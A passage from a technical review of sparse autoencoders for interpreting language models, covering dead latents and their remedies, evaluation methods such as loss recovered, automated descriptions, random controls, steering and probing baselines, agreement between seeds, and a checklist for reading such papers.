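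In April 2024, Anthropic adopted the same initialization, increased the L1 penalty gradually, and let decoder directions have any length. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so the researchers dropped resampling. They had not tested each change separately or tried the recipe beyond a few million latents.

### Giving dead latents a gradient

Anthropic's "ghost grads" gave dead latents a gradient through an extra reconstruction made from those latents alone. They helped considerably on one-layer models but made little difference in Anthropic's first tests on larger ones. The code also had a bug that treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. The researchers said they did not understand well why or when the method worked. After other improvements to training, neither ghost grads nor resampling lowered the loss further.

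#### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues' version, called AuxK, became the usual choice for TopK. It takes the error left by the main reconstruction, $\mathbf e=\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}$, and has the dead latents reconstruct it. Only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations take part, typically 512 of them. If $\hat{\mathbf e}$ is their reconstruction, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert_2^2+\tfrac1{32}\,\lVert\mathbf e-\hat{\mathbf e}\rVert_2^2 .$$

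Because the encoder has already computed the pre-activations, the extra term adds only about 10% to the computation.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies TopK autoencoders to embeddings used in medical search. With 9,216 latents and an L0 of 64 on Gemini embeddings, AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. Raising L0 to 256 instead of using AuxK left 374 dead.

AuxK works less well when the dictionary is wide and the code very sparse. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), such autoencoders needed far more data to revive their dead latents, and some never revived all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still found many dead latents at an L0 of 15 on artificial data, especially in Matryoshka autoencoders. Adapting the auxiliary loss to Matryoshka training reduced the number of dead latents. Most of these latents fired occasionally,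 but too rarely to be counted as alive within the detection window. This suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

#### The pre-activation penalty

For JumpReLU, Anthropic introduced a small penalty in January 2025 on latents that do not fire. With pre-activation $\pi_i$ and threshold $\theta_i$, it is

$$3\times10^{-6}\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i-\pi_i)\,\lVert\mathbf d_i\rVert_2 .$$

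A latent with a threshold of 0.1 and a pre-activation of −0.4 is 0.5 below its threshold, and the gradient pushes it upwards even though it is off. The coefficient has to be tiny because almost every latent is off on almost every token. Anthropic's printed formula uses the latent's final value $f_i$ where this report uses $\pi_i$. Since $f_i$ is zero whenever the latent is off, the penalty would then act almost entirely on the thresholds. Judging by the name "pre-act loss", the researchers probably meant $\pi_i$.

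They called the penalty extremely helpful. They also set each encoder bias so that the latent initially fires on $10{,}000/m$ of the data, where $m$ is the number of latents (1% for a million latents). Every latent therefore gets a gradient early in training. About 10,000 latents fire on each activation at first, and the sparsity penalty then reduces that number as it rises.

### Reading a histogram of firing rates

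A count of dead latents does not include those that fire only a few times. Researchers therefore calculate the share of tokens on which each latent fires and plot a histogram of these rates on a logarithmic scale. Dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, appear at the far right. Latents that never fire cannot be shown on this scale and must be counted separately.

In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, the histogram of latent firing rates had two peaks. Almost all the latents in the peak near $10^{-5}$, or one token in 100,000, were interpretable, while almost none in the peak near $10^{-7}$ were. A good training run has many latents in the higher-rate group, and that group extends to low rates, which means the autoencoder has found rare features. The two groups can overlap when the dictionary is very wide and the L1 penalty is strong. Bricken and colleagues could still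 separate them by also plotting each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder row and decoder direction.

Estimating the left end of the histogram accurately requires a lot of data. In a sample of 15 million tokens, a latent with a firing rate of $10^{-7}$ fires 1.5 times on average, so chance largely determines where it appears in the histogram.

Neel Nanda found a similar group when replicating this work. More than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder row. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The shared direction also appeared when training started from different random weights, which suggested that it was a real property of the language model.

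Anthropic later traced the direction to neurons that are weakly active throughout the data. Subtracting the decoder bias gives these neurons a nearly constant value at the encoder's input, so weights of the opposite sign act as an extra negative bias. When a latent that has not found a useful direction fires, training lowers its activation, partly through these weights. Many failed latents therefore end up with the same encoder row, while their decoder directions look random.

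With longer training, more of these latents became completely dead, so a rising number of dead latents may mean only that useless ones have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues saw no second peak in their TopK dictionaries, which apply AuxK to any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.

### Latents that are dead from the start

The usual remedies assume that latents die during training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that in some models most are dead before the first step. If the biases start at zero and the average activation is $\boldsymbol\mu$, a latent's pre-activation is

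$$\pi_i=\mathbf w_i\cdot\boldsymbol\mu+\mathbf w_i\cdot(\mathbf x-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, no input can make the latent fire, and if it is large and positive, the latent fires on every input. With TopK, a latent that always fires permanently fills one of the k slots, so other latents can never use it.

The severity depends on $\gamma$, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder rows and 100,000 inputs, the share of latents that ReLU always sets to zero is about

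$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4.26 is roughly how many standard deviations the most extreme input reaches. The share is about one in 100,000 for $\gamma=1$ and 39% for $\gamma=15$. Competition under TopK raises the second figure to about 98% if 64 of 8,192 latents can be active. AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures and has a $\gamma$ of about 15, did start with 98% dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ ranked the initial death rates well, with correlations of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

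Training can correct the offset, but only as fast as the decoder bias learns the average. On artificial data with a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK could not revive latents with negative pre-activations, because it also applies ReLU.

Starting the decoder bias at the mean or geometric median of the activations largely prevents dead latents and adds almost no computation. In a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and 25% with AuxK, but almost none were dead when the bias was set this way. A dictionary of 2,048 latents trained with this bias also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for a dictionary of 8,192 latents trained without it.

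Bricken and colleagues started the bias at the centre of the activations, but Anthropic's later recipes start it at zero. This difference may matter little for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents on every one they tried. Gao and colleagues also used a centred start, so an offset in the activations is unlikely to explain why 90% of their latents died without other countermeasures.

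### Low-rank activations and old momentum

Latents can also die because activations vary mainly in a few directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the effective rank. The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if activations vary equally in all of them, and is lower if a few dominate. It was about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a set of public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents.

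Wang et al. therefore project the random initial directions onto the part of the space where activations vary most. They combine this with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates only weights with a non-zero gradient. In ordinary Adam, the running average $\bar g$ keeps moving a latent's weights for many steps after the latent last fired, which can make it less likely to fire again. With a million latents on attention outputs, the two changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. He et al. turn off this running average for all weights, which should also prevent the drift, but they do not report the effect on dead latents.

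At very large widths, the new initialisation alone left more latents dead than AuxK did but had lower reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revives add little to reconstruction, so having few dead latents is weak evidence that a dictionary is good.

Simon and colleagues do not establish why low-rank activations produce dead latents, but their results suggest that competition under TopK is responsible. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components contain 99% of the variance, and only latents aligned with those directions can reach the top $k$. Centring the activations left 58% of latents dead after training. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every principal component has the same variance, eliminated these dead latents. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions,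 which a researcher can check on a single batch before training.

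## Judging a trained autoencoder

A trained autoencoder can have few dead latents and low reconstruction error but still misrepresent the language model. Researchers therefore also check how well the model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, whether the latents have clear descriptions, whether editing a latent has the expected effect, and whether the dictionary beats simpler tools at a practical task. The later checks take more work but are harder to pass with a poor dictionary.

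### Loss recovered

Reconstruction error counts every direction in activation space equally, although the model may rely on some directions much more than on others. The rise in the model's loss when the autoencoder's copy replaces the activation is therefore a better guide. Let $L$ be the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the copy in place, and $L_0$ the loss with zeros in place of the activation. The usual summary is the share of loss recovered:

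$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0-L}.$$

The share of loss recovered is 100% if replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction doesn't increase the model's loss, and 0% if the reconstruction does no better than zeros. The 4,096-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They consider such figures overestimates because a model without its MLP layer is a very weak baseline. In informal experiments, transformers trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similar percentages.

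The baseline is even weaker for the residual stream, where zeroing the activations erases the results of every earlier layer. The 16-million-latent dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss added by zeroing. Yet with the dictionary's copy in place of the activations, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. If the normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 12, for example, recovering 98.2% of the difference would still leave the loss 0.18 too high, which is a large gap between language models.

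Gao and colleagues prefer to report the equivalent training compute, but this requires knowing how loss falls with compute in the same family of models. Researchers without that information can at least report the rise in loss. A tiny average rise can hide a serious failure on rare text. If the dictionary misses a feature that occurs on one token in 100,000, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.00005.

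An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong directions, and too low an L0 is only one possible cause. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct L0 and number of latents. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three), whereas TopK found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, while the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

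This test is hard because the active features interfere strongly with one another. By the earlier estimate of $\sqrt{k/n}$, interference from 20 active features in 100 dimensions is about 0.45 of a feature's strength, compared with about 0.26 for 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that a solution exists, and the variance explained did not reveal that the other three designs had missed it.

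### Descriptions by people and language models

The most direct way to check whether latents make sense is to have someone read them. Adam Jermyn, one of Bricken and colleagues' co-authors, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn formed a hypothesis about each one and awarded up to 3 points for confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for its fit with the strongly activating tokens, 3 for its fit with the tokens the unit promotes, and 3 for its specificity. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, so Jermyn usually could not form a hypothesis about a neuron.

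The ratings covered the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples. Latents' weak activations fitted the hypotheses less well than their strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest this may be because a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the feature it should represent. The rating left out 460 of the 4,096 latents (11%) because they were dead or fired on less than one example in a million. The difference between latents and neurons is large, but it comes from one rater on the research team and a very small language model.

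A dictionary of 65,000 latents is too large for people to read through, so language models do most of the rating. They predict each latent's behaviour from a written description. Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict the latent's value on 540 tokens and calculated the correlation with the true values. In SAEBench, the score is the share of passages for which the model correctly predicts whether the latent fires (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

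A description's score depends on which passages are used to test it. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description saying it fires on every "stop" scored highly. If one in twenty uses of "stop" belongs to one of these phrases, that description is wrong 95% of the time it predicts activity. But these errors would barely lower its score on a test with 50 activating passages and 50 random ones, because few random passages contain "stop". The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

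Weighting passages by how often they occur in ordinary text also works poorly. When Bricken and colleagues tried it, almost all the weight went to tokens where the latent was inactive. Many scores fell close to zero, and a description could do well mostly by identifying when the latent is inactive. A better test includes near misses, which are passages containing the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, but in other contexts. These made up a third of the passages in Bricken and colleagues' main test.

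### Controls with random parts

An automated score means little without a control. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a transformer with randomised weights, and it outscored the dictionary for the real model. They had shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys what the model has learned. The high score came from latents that fired on a single token. Its other latents scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons, and worse than comparable latents from the real model. Jermyn rated the real model higher, partly because the rating also covered the tokens that a latent promotes.

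In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the weights in several ways, trained TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 32, and had a language model judge 100 latents from each. Among the smaller models, latents from the trained models scored better than those from the randomised ones, but the gap narrowed with size, and the results largely overlapped at 6.9 billion parameters. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the embeddings with fresh noise, which gave the same token a different vector each time it occurred.

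A random network can produce describable latents because it preserves sparse structure in its input. If a token's embedding is a sparse sum of directions, $\mathbf x=D\mathbf z$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)\mathbf z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse code $\mathbf z$. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that a random MLP layer may make the structure sparser.

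Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread increased in later layers, while latents from random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The random control therefore shows that a high average score is not evidence of learning, but it does not show that dictionaries from trained models contain nothing learned.

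#### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A third had a fixed random encoder, so that training could change only the decoder and the thresholds. With BatchTopK, an L0 of 160 and 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they got these scores:

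| Version | Variance explained | Classifying text with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions were also almost as accurate for the second version (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

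Training can still change the near-random directions substantially, which makes the result less damning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $\mathbf r$ has the form $0.8\,\mathbf r+0.6\,\mathbf u$, where $\mathbf u$ can be any unit vector at right angles to $\mathbf r$. The part that training can change therefore makes up 36% of the direction's squared length. In the two versions with restricted decoders, training could also change the encoder, which alone determines which text activates a latent. The random encoder is a stricter control for descriptions, and only about 30% of its latents had a description accuracy above 0.7.

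In 30 comparisons across three layers of two models, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at explaining variance in all of them, at classifying text in 21 and at editing facts in 20. But the margins were small given how severely the other autoencoders were handicapped, partly because with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The editing test could also hardly have detected a good dictionary on layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, where every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

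### Ablation and steering

An accurate description of the text that activates a latent doesn't show whether the language model uses that latent. Researchers can test this by switching the latent off (ablation) or strengthening it (steering). Bricken and colleagues held latents at a high value while the one-block model generated text, and the text matched their interpretations of those latents.

A latent can closely match a feature's direction and still fail such a test. In July 2026, Bal published a causal audit based mainly on the toy network that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions. For each of the 22 features that the network represented well, Bal found the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign, and presented the feature alone 500 times. If the latent never fired, Bal called it causally inert.

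According to the abstract, up to 77% of the latents that pass a standard similarity test (a cosine of at least 0.90) are inert. That figure comes from a deliberately poor dictionary with too high an L0, in which 17 of 22 matched latents never fired. But the 22 include matches below 0.90, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 18 latents in the poor dictionary passed and 3 of them were inert (17%). In a good dictionary, all 22 passed and 2 were inert (9%). These rates are better estimates for the toy network.

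The inert latents in the good dictionary arose because the network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, $\mathbf v$ and $-\mathbf v$, and the autoencoder learned one latent for each pair. Because a latent cannot be negative, it fires for the first feature and never for the second. By a measure that ignores signs, the latent matches both features almost perfectly. Someone who used it to monitor the second feature would miss that feature every time, although steering along the negative of the latent's direction strongly affected it. Researchers can avoid this mistake by checking the sign, or by checking whether the latent fires when the feature is present.

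Bal also tested an autoencoder for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. With the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of these latents never fired. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. A possibly more serious problem is that a single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, though this may be partly because the concept directions were estimated from so few prompts.

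### Supposed reasoning features

Claims that a latent represents an abstract concept need a harder test, because the latent may only be responding to words that often accompany the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines latents that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text and picking the latents whose activations differ most. But step-by-step solutions also contain more phrases like "wait" and "let us consider", so this method can just as easily pick a latent for one of those phrases.

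Ma and colleagues first posted the study in January 2026. They picked the top 100 latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The models included Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a DeepSeek reasoning model. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each latent into ordinary web text. This raised the activity of 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

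That range includes weak effects, and Ma and colleagues counted each latent's strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens, which makes a latent more likely to count as responsive. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, with maths problems as the reasoning text, 23 of the 100 latents responded strongly, 22 moderately or weakly, and 55 negligibly. In the main results, the share of latents with a strong response ranged from 23% to 66%.

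They used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining latents. The model generated a hypothesis about what each latent detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent. It also paraphrased passages of reasoning so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the latent. It had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and none of the latents passed. Many responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook problems.

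This is strong evidence against calling any of these latents a reasoning feature. It is weaker evidence that the latents are useless, since anyone who searches hard enough can probably find counterexamples for many imperfect detectors. Running the same search on latents with undisputed meanings would be a useful comparison. Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the latents. Accuracy stayed the same or fell on two benchmarks, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. But they added each direction at twice its highest normal strength, which could damage the model regardless of what the direction represents.

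#### Why sparsity favours simple cues

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this outcome. They model an activation during reasoning as

$$\mathbf h=a\,\mathbf v_1+b\,\mathbf g,$$

where $\mathbf v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf g$ is a part that varies with how the reasoning is worded. This second part has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. All the directions are at right angles, and the dictionary contains every one of them.

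An L1 penalty then shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda/2$, as in the one-latent case. The cue has one large coefficient and loses little. The other part has many small coefficients, with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and most of them disappear if $k$ is large. For $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the code keeps these shares of the squared length:

| Directions in the varying part | Cue | Varying part |
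|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 1% |

Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length left in the varying part is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

so it falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. They prove a similar result for TopK. The cause differs from that of absorption, which requires one feature to occur only alongside another. Here a behaviour is hard to represent just because it is spread over many directions.

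The argument depends on the theorem's assumption that reasoning is spread out in this way. It also treats the dictionary as fixed, whereas a trained one might learn extra directions for common combinations. Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation for their experiments and leave open whether many latents together could represent reasoning. But it applies to any complex behaviour with a reliable verbal cue, so there is the same reason to doubt a latent labelled "deception" or "planning".

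### Comparisons with simpler tools

SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, scores autoencoders on eight evaluations, including loss recovered, automated descriptions, absorption, classifying text and editing facts. Across more than 200 autoencoders, better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. SAEBench mostly compares autoencoders with one another, and even the best may be worse than a tool that needs no dictionary.

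Whether an autoencoder looks good can depend on the baseline. Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on single latents for 61 tasks, such as recognising sentiment or language, and these did much better than classifiers trained on single entries of the residual stream. But those entries have no special meaning, so they are a weak baseline. An ordinary linear probe is a stronger one because it uses all the entries at once.

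#### Probing

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared classifiers trained on small sets of latents with logistic regression and other standard methods trained on the full activations. They used 113 classification datasets and chose conditions in which a dictionary of ready-made concepts ought to help: few training examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

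Methods using latents performed best on some datasets, but a researcher has to know in advance when to use them. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, once with latents among the options and once without. Including latents did not consistently improve results on the test data. Latents also helped them notice wrong labels and misleading patterns in datasets, but simple methods without a dictionary could find these too.

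#### Steering

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of detecting concepts and steering Gemma 2 models towards them. The concepts came from descriptions of *Gemma Scope* latents, so each concept had a designated latent in the dictionary. A language model gave each steered answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

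| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.89 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Autoencoder latent | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. It needs no dictionary but needs labelled examples, which the autoencoder did not use.

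#### Replies from defenders

Steering failed in *AxBench* partly because the benchmark chose latents by their descriptions. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in 2025 that the latents that best detect a concept in text are often not the ones that make the model write about it. After they removed latents with little effect on the relevant output tokens, steering scores improved two- to threefold and became competitive with some methods trained on labelled data. Prompting remains a very strong alternative and takes much less effort.

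Kenny Peng and colleagues defended dictionaries more broadly the same year. They accept that dictionaries are often poor tools for acting on concepts researchers already know, since researchers can train a better detector directly on labelled examples. In their view, a dictionary's real use is discovering concepts that nobody thought to label. This fits the base64 example, where Bricken and colleagues found a distinction they had not been looking for. But discovery is harder to score than classification, and a fair test would still have to compare the dictionary with other ways of exploring the same data.

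### Agreement between random seeds

If a dictionary reflects the language model's own features, training it again with a different random seed should give mostly the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) tested this by pairing the latents of two dictionaries that differed only in seed. The pairs fell into two groups, one with very similar directions and one with largely unrelated directions. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a close counterpart. This share was generally higher for smaller models and narrower dictionaries.

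Bricken and colleagues had found more agreement in a different test. They compared dictionaries for two one-block transformers trained from different seeds and measured whether latents fired on the same tokens. The median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The 0.72 is not directly comparable with the 30%, because two latents can fire on similar text without having the same direction.

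The random initialization may have a lasting effect on the dictionary. After 5% of training in one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs, most directions were still near their starting points, but the autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. If small adjustments to random directions account for most of the improvement during training, different initializations should produce different dictionaries.

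Two dictionaries can contain the same information even when their individual latents differ. For example, a dictionary with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ spans the same plane as one with $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$, although no direction in one has a cosine above 0.71 with a direction in the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes agreement between individual latents from agreement between the subspaces they span. It also builds a dictionary by pooling latents from several seeds, removing duplicates and keeping the most stable ones.

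Changes to training can also reduce instability between seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of this instability to the encoder and decoder being free to move independently. Its training method significantly improved agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, including TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. According to the paper, an earlier design, the archetypal autoencoder, seemed stable only because the runs shared the same initialisation.

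Two training runs can produce the same error, as happened with the shared encoder direction in Nanda's replication, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is correct. But a latent that appears in only one of several runs is a poor basis for a claim about the language model.

### A checklist for reading a paper

1. **The set-up.** Look for the model, layer, site, training text, number of latents and L0. If the paper tried only one L0, its latents may be mixtures that a different value would have separated.
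2. **Fidelity.** Look for the actual rise in the language model's loss. A percentage relative to zeros can look excellent even when the model has become much worse.
3. **Selection.** Check whether the examples are a random sample or the best ones, and how many dead or rare latents the authors left out.
4. **False alarms.** A description should hold for weak activations and for near misses, such as the same words in another context.
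5. **Missed cases.** Check how often the latent fails to fire when the concept is present. Absorption can leave gaps that its strongest examples never reveal.
6. **Random controls.** An automated score needs a comparison with a randomised language model or an autoencoder with a random encoder.
7. **The right kind of intervention.** Someone who wants to monitor a concept needs a latent that fires whenever it is present. Someone who wants to steer needs evidence that changing the latent affects the intended behaviour and little else.
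8. **Abstract labels.** For a latent called "reasoning" or "deception", look for tests with telltale words in unrelated text and with paraphrases that avoid those words.
9. **Baselines.** Compare the results with a linear probe, a difference in means, a prompt and the model's own neurons, and check whether each method had the same labelled data.
10. **Repetition.** See whether the main finding holds for another seed, preferably with a different initialisation, and for another dictionary width.
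11. **Scope.** Most of these tests used open models with at most 12 billion parameters. A claim about a much larger model needs its own evidence.
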